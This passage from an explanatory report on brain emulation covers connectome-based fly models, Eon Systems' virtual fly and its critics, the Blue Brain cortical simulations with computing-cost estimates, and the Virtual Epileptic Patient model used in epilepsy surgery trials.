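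The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions, neurons that signal without spiking, and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate. In most of their tests, they check only whether one neuron activates or blocks another, and a simple model can often get that right even when its rates are wrong.

### Wiring combined with a visual task

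A circuit's wiring diagram doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong its synapses are. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) estimated these properties by training a model of the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share their settings, which leaves 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. Without using any recordings of neural activity, the team adjusted these numbers by machine learning until the network, with the help of a small decoder, could estimate motion in film clips.

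Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect moving edges.

The model needed both the measured wiring and the training. With the measured wiring and random settings, it still predicted the preference for light or dark well, but not the preferred direction of motion. Training worked poorly when the team supplied only the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons.

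The 50 versions also show that a model can perform a task well using the wrong mechanism. All had the same wiring, but in some a T4 cell preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly, while in others it preferred downward motion. The average task error was 5.297 in the first group and 5.316 in the second. The reversal hardly matters to an engineer who wants a motion detector, but someone who wants a copy could easily overlook about 0.4 per cent of extra error and end up with cells that prefer the opposite direction to those in the fly.

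The model omits electrical synapses, neuromodulation and every visual task except motion detection. The team assembled a local wiring pattern from separate reconstructions and repeated it across the eye, so the model doesn't represent any individual fly. Training takes additional computation, which the table above excludes because it covers only running a model.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had "uploaded" a fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, is Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 survey by Zanichelli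 and colleagues.

The company's technical explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes combining three published parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as the taste of sugar into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and reads the activity of a few output neurons. These readings determine when separate controllers, which Eon had trained to imitate real flies, move the joints to make the body walk, turn or groom. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They call the visual system's activity "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does.

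So the brain model doesn't coordinate the legs. In a real fly, the legs are coordinated largely by the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) reports that the cord has about 20,000 neurons and that about 1,300 descending neurons carry signals to it from the brain. Eon's interface uses only a few of those descending neurons and omits the cord.

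Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, described in a 2026 preprint, *The digital sphinx*. They linked the output of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's legs through an artificial network, then trained that network by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements, until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come mainly from the trained network. A realistic walk is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is accurate.

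The experiment also has weaknesses. In one of the three reviews that *eLife* published with the preprint, the reviewer objects that Brunton's team never replaced the worm connectome with a random network to see whether it mattered. Other reviewers point out that a worm's neurons produce rhythms for crawling, which training might have reused for walking. It's also unclear how closely the experiment resembles Eon's method. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. In both accounts, the leg movements come from something other than the fly's connectome.

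The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that moves well can hide a bad brain model. If the controllers turn almost any signal into a smooth step, viewers can't tell whether the signal was right. The foundation wants teams to compare activity in the model with activity in real flies. It exaggerates when it calls the movements hard-coded scripts, since Eon trained its controllers, but this doesn't weaken the objection.

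The case for feeding and grooming is stronger, because Shiu and colleagues had tested those circuits in live flies two years earlier. The video also shows that the circuits can switch behaviours on and off in a moving body. Eon could test how much the wiring contributes by repeating the demonstration with shuffled connections, as the 2024 study did for feeding, but its account includes no such test. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

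### Why a feeding reflex says little about memory

Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model must contain for them to call it an emulation. The requirements in their table are an accurate connectome covering nearly all the neurons in the body, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting systems of neuromodulators, and a time resolution of microseconds. Shiu's model has the measured wiring of a brain and little else on the list. A model that met every requirement could still be inaccurate, since Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate measurement.

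Although nobody has shown that a faithful simulation of a fly needs all of these features, computing power is no reason to leave them out. Even if they increased the five-compartment fly model's computation a thousandfold, it would need about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, well within the rated speed of one Rubin chip. But researchers don't have the measurements to put into such a model.

Success with the feeding circuit doesn't show that a team can skip these measurements when the aim is to copy an individual. Shiu and colleagues built their model from one fly and tested its predictions on others. This works because hungry flies in general extend the proboscis to sugar, whatever the differences between their brains. A copy of an individual's memories has to reproduce those differences. Even genetically identical flies have different habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right that persists for days.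 A test of individual copying would have to check whether the model of a left-turning fly also turns left.

Shiu's model can't learn, because its synapses have fixed strengths. Its response to sugar stays the same after repeated exposure. Male flies, by contrast, remember being rejected by a female. To reproduce this, a model needs a rule for how each synapse changes with experience, and the rule may depend on molecules that electron microscope images barely show. A model with every synaptic strength right on the day of the scan but the wrong rule for changing them would pass a feeding test that day, then gradually stop resembling the animal as both gained experience.

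It's also unclear which differences in wiring store memories. In worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between animals, and researchers don't know how much of this variation a simulation needs to reproduce. Synapse counts may be enough to predict a strong reflex but too coarse to recover something that one animal learned.

The roadmap proposes training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the copy gives the trained response, which would test this directly. If the copy failed, researchers would also want recordings of the same animal's neurons to find out why. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine wiring and activity from one individual as exceptionally rare. No team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to start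 with worms, young zebrafish and flies, and to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals. Modellers could then remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the predictions fail.

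## Blue Brain: simulating cortical tissue to explain it

The Blue Brain Project, which ran in Lausanne, Switzerland, from 2005 to 2024, aimed to model the tissue itself, whereas the fly modellers aimed to reproduce a behaviour. Its best-known model represents about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, with no body and no task. The project's founder, Henry Markram, and his colleagues wanted to explain how such tissue produces its electrical activity. They included branching dendrites, ion channels and several kinds of synapse because they expected these parts to matter. *Modernizing the NEURON Simulator for Sustainability, Portability, and Performance* describes the result as a biophysical model of the tissue, no longer just a model of a signal-processing network.

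The Human Brain Project, a European programme that Markram helped to start in 2013, had the same aim on a larger scale and was intended to build up to simulating a whole human brain. According to Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*, it involved 155 institutions in 19 countries and had a total budget of 607 million euros.

### How a program computes a detailed neuron

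A compartment model starts from the shape of a real neuron. Researchers stain a cell, trace its branches under a microscope and store them as a tree of thin tubes. The program then cuts the tubes into pieces so short that it can treat the voltage within each one as uniform. Every piece obeys the same equation:

C × dV/dt = current from neighbouring pieces − current through ion channels − current through synapses

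V is the voltage across the membrane, and C is the charge needed to change that voltage by one unit. The current through one type of channel is g × p × (V − E), where g is the conductance with all those channels open, p is the fraction that are open, and E is the voltage at which no net current flows through them. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, p for the sodium channels that start a spike is m³h, where m is the probability that each of three fast gates is open and h is the probability that a slower gate, which later shuts the channel, is still open. All four gates must be open for current to flow.

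Blue Brain used a simulator called NEURON, whose default time step is a fortieth of a millisecond. At each step, the program goes through the same cycle:

1. It delivers any spikes that are due, which opens channels at the receiving synapses.
2. It calculates the current through every type of channel and every synapse in every piece.
3. It solves for the new voltages of all the pieces of a neuron together, because each piece affects its neighbours. A neuron's branches form a tree without loops, so this work grows only in proportion to the number of pieces.
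4. It moves every gate towards the position that suits the new voltage.
5. It checks whether the voltage near the start of the axon has passed the threshold. If so, it schedules a spike at each receiving synapse after a suitable delay.

An invented example shows why the steps have to be so short. Suppose a sodium channel's fast gates are each 5 per cent open, would settle at 50 per cent at the present voltage, and approach that value with a time constant of a quarter of a millisecond. After one step, they are 9.3 per cent open. All three must be open at once, so if the slow gate hasn't moved, the fraction of open channels rises more than sixfold, from 0.0125 to 0.08 per cent. More sodium then flows in, which raises the voltage and opens more gates. A program with steps of a whole millisecond would miss most of this runaway rise.

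### Rebuilding a piece of cortex from partial data

The project's main result came ten years after it began. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) modelled part of the cortex that handles touch from the hind limb in two-week-old rats. The version they used for most tests has 31,346 neurons. About 8 million connections link them, each made up of several synapses, for a total of about 37 million synapses.

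The team combined data from many rats because nobody had measured everything the model needed in one animal. They recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons and traced the shapes of 1,009. They made varied copies of these shapes, placed them at the densities found in real tissue, and used an algorithm to select synapses from the places where branches came close to each other. The model neurons have up to 13 types of ion channel. An automated search adjusted the density of each type until the model neurons fired much as recorded ones did.

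Data on synapses were much sparser. The model has 1,941 kinds of connection between neurons of different shapes, and no one had measured the strength of the vast majority. Where published measurements existed, the simulated responses were too weak. Markram and colleagues concluded that the published strengths were about three times too low for excitatory synapses, which push a neuron towards firing, and about two times too low for inhibitory ones, which hold it back. They raised the strengths to fit the measured responses and gave each remaining kind of connection the average for its broad class. For ten kinds not used in the fitting, the predicted and measured responses had a moderate correlation of 0.6. These strengths matter because they affect the balance between excitation and inhibition, which largely determines how the whole circuit behaves.

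The model also leaves out glia, blood vessels, gap junctions and neuromodulation, and its synapses don't change through learning. It simulates only the first 60 micrometres of each axon and treats the rest as a delay, calculated from the axon's length and a signal speed of 0.3 metres per second.

### What the simulated tissue reproduced

The paper's main claim is that the simulations reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". The team had fitted the cells and synapses, but didn't then adjust them to make the network results match the experiments.

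The most convincing test varied the calcium in the fluid around the cells. Calcium makes synapses more likely to release their chemicals, and it affects some types of synapse more than others. The team joined seven copies of the circuit into a virtual slice of 139,834 neurons. At 2 millimoles per litre, the usual concentration in laboratory dishes, the slice produced slow bursts of activity about once a second. At 1 millimole per litre, closer to the level in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. Markram and colleagues then repeated the test in 12 real slices from two rats, adding extra potassium to make the tissue more active. Nine slices produced regular bursts at the higher calcium level. At the lower level, two produced sparse bursts.

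The team also compared the model with other groups' experiments on living animals. They imitated the flick of a whisker by activating 60 incoming fibres, and repeated the trial 200 times. Most cells that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells usually responded first, as in real rats. However, fewer cells reduced their firing in the model than in the animals. In another test, the model reproduced the division between neurons that fire along with the rest of the population and neurons that fire independently of it. It also suggested that most of the independent neurons are inhibitory, which the original experiment had not shown.

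These successes depend on the team's choice to run all the comparisons with living animals close to the calcium level at which the circuit switches between bursting and irregular firing. For example, certain trios of neurons fired in a precise, repeating order, as they do in living animals, when the model's calcium level was 1.25 millimoles but not when it was 1.0. The paper gives the range in living animals as 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as they fall asleep. Using nearly the same setting throughout is much better than adjusting it for each test, but the match with living brains is less convincing because it holds only near that setting. The model also failed to reproduce the way living cortex alternates between two stable states, one active and one quiet. Markram and colleagues suspect that this requires other brain regions or neuromodulation.

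### The computing cost of one neuron

Markram and colleagues don't give the number of operations per neuron, but it can be roughly estimated. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, with three kinds of gate, take about 120 operations per step. If a typical piece of membrane has six types of channel with two kinds of gate each, it needs about 500. The 37 million synapses come to about 1,180 per neuron. An excitatory synapse in this model has two types of receptor, each with a current that rises and then decays, so 20 operations per step is a reasonable guess. Assuming a neuron has 300 pieces of membrane, they account for most of the total.

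| One neuron | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed: pieces of membrane | 300 | 500 | 40,000 | 6 × 10^9 |
| Detailed: synapses | 1,180 | 20 | 40,000 | 9 × 10^8 |
| Point neuron: cell | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^4 |
| Point neuron: synapses | 1,180 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^3 |

The detailed neuron needs about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s and the point neuron about 10^4, a ratio of roughly 600,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 million FLOP/s for a point neuron, which reduces the ratio to about 23,000. Their figure for a neuron with five compartments is equivalent to 0.8 million FLOP/s per compartment, so 300 such compartments would need 2.4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. The computing power needed for a detailed neuron is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 30, but on any of these figures it is at least hundreds of times what a point neuron needs.

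At 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, the 2015 circuit needs 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s to run in real time. The team ran its later simulations on IBM Blue Gene/Q machines, the largest of which had a theoretical peak of about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, though real programs run well below the peak. Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues report in *CoreNEURON* (2019) that reorganising how NEURON stores and processes its data made five network models run two to seven times faster and cut memory use by a factor of four to seven.

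The size of the circuit also depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Markram and colleagues simulated circuits ranging from tens of minicolumns (narrow vertical groups of neurons in the cortex) to 1,000. Small circuits switched between bursting and irregular firing at much higher calcium levels. The level stopped changing at about 300 minicolumns, roughly the size of the 31,346-neuron circuit. A smaller model would have needed less computing power but would have given the wrong calcium level for the switch.

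Markram has also given estimates for the human brain: about 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation, and about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a molecular simulation in real time. The first estimate looks low for neurons like those in the rat model. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, which would need 10^20 FLOP/s at 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, or 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at the lower rate. A machine capable of 10^18 FLOP/s could still simulate them, but at between a quarter and a hundredth of real speed, which would be acceptable in most research.

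The molecular figure is 400 billion times higher. It is just below 10^30, the roadmap's figure for tracking the locations of protein complexes, and far below 10^43, its figure for single molecules, so "molecular" can't mean following every molecule separately. The molecular figure would be relevant to someone studying, for example, how a drug that alters one protein changes brain activity, but it isn't an estimate of what thinking requires. Even the drug study would seldom need results in real time.

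### When the experiment requires the detail

A scientist may need a part in the model even if the brain's behaviour could be reproduced without it, because the experiment involves changing that part. For example, scientists can simulate silencing one class of inhibitory neuron only if the model contains that class. When Markram and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, silencing the inhibitory cells that connect near the bodies of other neurons pushed the circuit towards bursting more strongly than silencing other inhibitory cells did. It would be very hard to silence every cell of one class, and no others, in living tissue.

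This justifies only the detail that the experiment involves. The calcium experiment needed synapses that react differently to calcium, which point neurons can also have. In the model, lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimoles reduced the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory effects by a factor of about 3.5, and the team thinks this is probably what stops the bursts. Markram and colleagues acknowledge that theorists had already shown with much simpler models that the balance between excitation and inhibition changes a network's state. Their paper doesn't compare the circuit with a version that has the same synapses but simpler neurons, so it doesn't show that this result required the branching dendrites, which account for most of the computation.

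Research on the local field potential, the voltage that an electrode picks up in the fluid between neurons, provides a better case for simulating dendrites. This voltage depends on where currents enter and leave each cell, which a point neuron can't represent because it has no spatial extent. Neuroscientists had generally assumed that the signal came from synaptic currents and the passive return currents that balance them. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, describes how Reimann and colleagues used Blue Brain's models to challenge this in 2013. In their simulation, currents through voltage-sensitive channels dominated the signal. The model also predicted that spikes contaminate the signal heavily at around 150 cycles per second, which other researchers confirmed.

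Other questions require parts that the 2015 model lacks. *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit* examines how ageing affects cortical tissue through its energy supply, so its circuit includes blood vessels and 42,362 astrocytes, glial cells that help supply neurons with energy. The circuit has 129,348 neurons, but the researchers simulated only 27,962 of them, fewer than in 2015.

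### Larger circuits and the end of the projects

Blue Brain's later models covered more cortex. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* used a section with 211,712 neurons, nearly seven times as many as in 2015. The neurons still lacked most of their synapses, because the axons that would form them come from outside the modeled region. The researchers replaced the missing input with random noise at each cell body, and adjusted the noise until the circuit fired at low, irregular rates like living cortex. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues developed this method in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (2026). The method is reasonable, but it makes realistic background activity weaker evidence for the model, since the noise was adjusted to produce it.

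The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses as "modeled", about as many neurons as in a mouse brain. The totals don't show how many neurons the team ever simulated together. Simulating 70 million neurons in real time would require 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron.

The project ended in 2024, and an independent non-profit foundation took over its support for other researchers in 2025. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. Scientists had disagreed for more than a decade about whether building such models would also bring them closer to understanding the brain.

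### Does more detail bring more understanding?

In *From circuits to behavior: a bridge too far?* (2012), the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini argued that researchers cannot explain behaviour directly from circuits and need an intermediate level, the computations that groups of neurons perform. One example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Different circuits can perform the same computation, so researchers could simulate every synapse in a circuit and still not know which computation it performs.

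The dispute became public in July 2014, when several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission about the Human Brain Project. They considered its approach too narrow, objected to the removal of research on cognition from its core plans, and asked for an independent review. The letter shows that many researchers disagreed with the project's priorities and management, but it isn't evidence of whether detailed simulation works. The project later changed its leadership and put more weight on shared tools. Its main legacy is EBRAINS, a digital research service that, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, offers data, brain atlases, simulation software and access to computers.

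Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers, running three video games. They knew every connection and could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game from starting. These transistors were parts of general-purpose circuits, such as circuits for adding numbers, that only one game happened to need. A neuroscientist who didn't know this might have called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". None of the methods revealed how the chip processes information, although engineers understand it completely.

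A perfect simulation and unlimited data were therefore not enough to understand the chip. This counts against the hope that understanding will follow once a model is complete, and equally against studying real brains with the same methods, which Jonas and Kording were mainly criticizing. A chip is also designed, with a neat hierarchy that a brain may not have.

The philosopher Miłkowski argues that a scientist must first say exactly which phenomenon a model should explain. A complete explanation, in his view, then includes every part that makes a causal difference to that phenomenon, and nothing else. An explanation of how a mousetrap works can leave out who made the metal parts, because a different manufacturer wouldn't change whether it catches mice. A model with enough irrelevant parts becomes as hard to understand as the thing it models, a problem known as Bonini's paradox. Miłkowski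 contrasts Blue Brain with Spaun, a model with far simpler neurons that performs eight set tasks.

He found no clear phenomenon for Blue Brain as a whole to explain. Its makers had picked a column of cortex, and nobody knew whether such a column has a function of its own. He compares the column to an arbitrary length of the digestive tract. Still, he regards the project as an environment in which researchers can build explanatory models, as Reimann's group did for the local field potential. Others have since used it that way. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* uses the same 31,346-neuron circuit to predict what a camera would record from cortex stained with a dye that responds to voltage.

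Miłkowski also complained that Blue Brain had published no tests of how far the whole model diverged from the evidence. The 2015 paper answered much of that complaint a few months later. His main point still holds, as the calcium experiment illustrates. The resulting explanation fits into two sentences and concerns the calcium sensitivity of a few types of synapse. The large model helped the team find this explanation, but the explanation leaves out most of the model's detail.

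### One simulator, many rival models

The best defence of large simulations is that researchers can use them to test many models of the brain, without assuming that one detailed model will explain it. In *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations*, Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) distinguish a model, a set of equations with all its numbers filled in, from a simulator, the software that runs it. They compare simulators to calculus, which Newton needed to work out the orbits his law of gravitation implied, but could also have used for a different law. Each candidate model of a circuit is a hypothesis, and researchers use the simulator to work out what electrodes or scanners should record if that hypothesis is true. Einevoll, Destexhe and their colleagues all took part in the Human Brain Project and had an interest in its funding, though their argument doesn't depend on that.

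They agree with the critics on a good deal. More biological detail "does not by itself mean that the model is more realistic", they write, and point neurons can reproduce recorded spikes very well. They want simulators at three levels: detailed neurons, point neurons, and equations for the average activity of whole populations. They think the research question should determine which one a researcher uses. They also expect that several models with different parameter values will usually fit the same recordings equally well until new experiments rule some out.

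Simulators could also help with the problem that Jonas and Kording exposed. Einevoll and colleagues propose testing data analysis methods on simulated networks, where researchers know the right answer in advance. If a method can't recover the connections of a simulated network, researchers have little reason to trust it on a brain. The simulated network doesn't have to be an accurate copy of any real tissue for this purpose.

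Comparing rival models requires many more runs than demonstrating one. Even the 2015 study used 42 versions of its circuit to check that the switch between bursting and irregular firing didn't depend on one particular reconstruction. Simulating one second of all 42 virtual slices takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP at the rate estimated above, and the team repeated this for a range of calcium levels. Kumbhar and colleagues note that large projects using NEURON each have supercomputer allocations of millions of core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour).

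Uncertain values increase the total further. Suppose a team is unsure of ten numbers in the 31,346-neuron circuit and wants to try three values of each in every combination, which takes 59,049 runs. At ten simulated seconds per run, the detailed circuit needs 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 15 days on a machine that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s. With point neurons, the same search needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or six hours on a laptop that sustains 10^10 FLOP/s. Trying only a sample of the combinations would reduce both totals but not the ratio between them. A team with a fixed amount of computing must therefore choose between testing a few hypotheses in fine detail and testing hundreds of thousands of simpler ones.

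## Virtual brains for planning epilepsy surgery

Viktor Jirsa's group at Aix-Marseille University developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a brain model, to help doctors find where a patient's seizures start. French hospitals have been testing it in a randomised surgical trial. The model divides the whole brain into only 162 regions and does not simulate individual neurons, even though a wrong prediction can injure a patient.

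About 50 million people have epilepsy, and drugs fail to control seizures in roughly a third of them. Some of these patients can have surgery to remove the epileptogenic zone, the set of regions that starts the seizures. Avigdor, Ho and colleagues (2026) report in *Epilepsy surgery outcomes and their determinants* that only about 50 to 70 per cent of patients become seizure-free after surgery.

One reason is that the zone is hard to find. In difficult cases, surgeons implant thin electrodes deep in the brain and wait for the patient to have seizures, a procedure known as stereo-EEG. The electrodes sample only some regions, and a seizure can involve several connected regions almost at once. A seizure may therefore have started in a region without an electrode before spreading to the first region where it was recorded.

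### From a patient's scans to a list of regions

Wang, Woodman and colleagues, in *Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP)*, a 2022 preprint, describe how they build a model of one patient:

1. An MRI scan shows the patient's anatomy, and software divides it into 162 regions.
2. A second type of MRI detects how water moves along nerve fibres. From this, a program traces 15 million likely fibre paths and counts how many link each pair of regions. The counts become connection strengths, scaled so that the strongest is 1.
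3. A CT scan shows where the electrodes ended up. The distance from each region to each electrode contact determines how strongly the region's activity should appear in that contact's recording.
4. Every region receives the same small set of equations, a neural mass model called the Epileptor.
5. The program adjusts the excitability of each region, along with a few other numbers, until the simulated recordings resemble the patient's own.
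6. The regions where the simulated seizure starts earliest get the highest scores. The doctors receive a list of these regions and a map of them on the patient's scan.

*Brain Modelling as a Service*, a 2021 description of the software, sorts brain regions into those that can start a seizure by themselves, those that only join one, and those that stay healthy.

### A seizure in two equations

The version of the Epileptor used for fitting has two variables per region. One, x, stands for the region's activity and can change quickly. The other, z, changes slowly and determines when a seizure starts and stops:

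dx/dt = 1 − x³ − 2x² − z + 3.1

dz/dt = (1/τ) × [4(x − x₀) − z − K × Σ w(x′ − x)]

x₀ is the region's excitability, and τ sets how long seizures last. The sum covers all the other regions, where x′ is each one's activity and w is the strength of its connection. K scales all the connections together.

An unconnected region has repeated seizures if its x₀ is between about −2.06 and −1.03. While the region is quiet, x is below −1.3 and z slowly falls. When z drops below about 2.9, the first equation no longer has a stable quiet state, so x jumps to about 0.7 and a seizure begins. The high activity makes z rise. When z reaches 4.1, the seizing state disappears, x falls back to about −2, and the cycle starts again. A region with x₀ of −2.5 never seizes on its own, because its z settles at about 3.2, above the 2.9 threshold for a seizure.

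Connections can change this. If a neighbour is having a seizure, its x′ is higher than x, which pushes z down. A region with x₀ of −2.2 is quiet by itself, but a seizing neighbour will make it seize too if K × w is about 0.4. Quiet neighbours can restrain an excitable region, so the program can't identify the epileptogenic zone from excitability alone.

The equations describe the course of a seizure without representing the cells that produce it. *Individual structural connectivity defines propagation networks in partial epilepsy*, a 2016 paper on the same model, links the slow variable to metabolism, tissue oxygen and ion concentrations outside cells. A surgeon can decide what to remove without knowing which of these is responsible.

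### Less arithmetic than one detailed neuron

Once the program has fitted the model, doctors can try out surgery on the model. Wang and colleagues simulate this with a fuller version of the Epileptor, which has six variables per region and also produces the rapid discharges seen in recordings. They use steps of half a millisecond, or 2,000 per simulated second. A hundred arithmetic operations per step is a generous allowance for each region's six short equations, and each connection needs about three.

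| | Number | Operations per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 162 | 100 | 2,000 | 3 × 10^7 |
| Connections between regions | 26,082 | 3 | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10^8 |

The total is about 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Converting the activity into signals at 128 electrode contacts would add less than 50%. A laptop that sustains 10^10 FLOP/s could run this virtual brain at least 30 times faster than real time. The model of a whole human brain takes no more arithmetic than a single detailed neuron in Blue Brain's simulated rat tissue, which needs an estimated 2.4 × 10^8 to 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

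### Fitting the model to the patient

Finding the excitabilities takes much more computing than running the finished model. The program must estimate nearly 500 unknown numbers, including an excitability and two starting values for each region. It starts with a guess, such as every region being healthy. It then simulates the seizure, compares the result with the strength of the recorded signal over time, and works out which changes would improve the match. It repeats these steps up to 20,000 times. Wang and colleagues redo the whole search 100 times, leaving out one randomly chosen contact each time, to see whether the answer depends on any single contact. One seizure can therefore require up to two million simulations.

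For a rough total, suppose the two-variable model covers a seizure in 200 steps of about 80,000 operations each, and that working out the best changes takes three times as much arithmetic as the simulation. Two million rounds then take 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP. Simulating 100 seconds after one virtual surgery takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP, so the fit needs more than 6,000 times as much. If the searches all settled after a tenth of the permitted rounds, the fit would still need over 600 times as much.

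Doctors usually have several seizures to fit the model to. Wang and colleagues also use a second method, which shows how uncertain the answer is. It draws 8,000 sets of values, and each set takes many more simulations. Even the first method's full two million rounds would take the laptop less than four hours. The same amount of arithmetic would simulate about 0.6 seconds of activity in Blue Brain's rat circuit.

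The review *Multimodal artificial intelligence in epilepsy* nevertheless lists high computing demands among the method's drawbacks. Much of that computing probably goes into repeated fitting and processing scans, but some versions of the model are also far larger. Wang and colleagues' high-resolution version represents the brain's surface with about 260,000 points, each covering roughly a square millimetre. If every point takes input from 100 neighbours, the simulation needs around 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as the regional model.

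Fitting the high-resolution model is the harder problem, because with three unknowns per point, the program would have to estimate some 780,000 numbers from the same electrodes. Wang and colleagues use it to generate test data but fit only the regional model. More computing power would speed up the search, but the electrodes would still provide too few measurements.

### Comparisons with doctors and with surgery

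The model is hard to test because nobody can observe the true epileptogenic zone directly. For this reason, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 30 virtual patients in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*. In the 2022 preprint, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with one synthetic case. They made three regions epileptogenic in the high-resolution model, used it to generate artificial recordings, and fitted the regional model to those recordings. Both fitting methods found the right three regions. This is good evidence that the fitting works, but weaker evidence that it works for patients, because the simulated seizure came from the same Epileptor equations that the fitted model uses.

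The main test on real patients is retrospective. Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling*, applied the model to 53 people who had already had stereo-EEG at a Marseille hospital. Two specialists had identified each patient's epileptogenic regions from the recordings, using a standard index of fast activity to help. On average, 64 per cent of the regions the model flagged were also on the specialists' list, but the model found only 44 per cent of the regions on that list. It found 38 per cent of the listed regions in patients with a visible abnormality on MRI and 54 per cent in those without one.

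These percentages measure agreement with the specialists, who may have been wrong. The outcome of surgery is a better test. Of the 28 patients who had an operation, 14 became free of seizures.

| Average per patient | Seizure-free | Not seizure-free |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the specialists' regions removed | 92% | 67% |
| Share of the model's regions removed | 91% | 55% |
| Regions flagged only by the model and left in place | 0.07 | 1.64 |

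The last row shows that when surgery failed, the surgeons had usually left behind at least one region that the model had flagged and the specialists hadn't. Some of those regions may have caused the remaining seizures. But widespread epilepsy is harder to cure and may also lead the model to flag more regions, which would produce the same pattern even if removing the extra regions wouldn't have helped. The two specialists who had defined the clinical zone also judged how much of each region the surgeons had removed, so their judgments could have been biased.

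Wang and colleagues analysed the same cohort differently, measuring the proportion of regions flagged by the model that lay outside the tissue surgeons had removed. The proportion was 3 per cent in 12 seizure-free patients and 41 per cent in 13 others. The standard index gave 15 per cent in the seizure-free group. They acknowledge that large resections helped to produce the low figure, because a larger resection is more likely to include a flagged region by chance.

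One patient's case shows how difficult it is to test a virtual operation. Surgeons removed 19 regions, and the patient's seizures stopped. In the model, removing the seven regions that the doctors considered epileptogenic only weakened the seizures, while removing all 19 ended them. Removing just four regions was also enough in the model if K was high, or six if K was low. Surgeons would want this kind of advice, but no one can now find out whether the smaller operation would have worked for this patient.

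### The EPINOV trial

A randomised trial called EPINOV, which started in June 2019, can show whether the model improves treatment. According to a copy of its registry entry, trials.co's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2018), patients are randomly assigned to groups, and doctors receive the model's results before planning surgery for only one group. The main measure of success is freedom from seizures, without disabling side effects, 12 months later. The trial is open-label, so the doctors know which group each patient is in.

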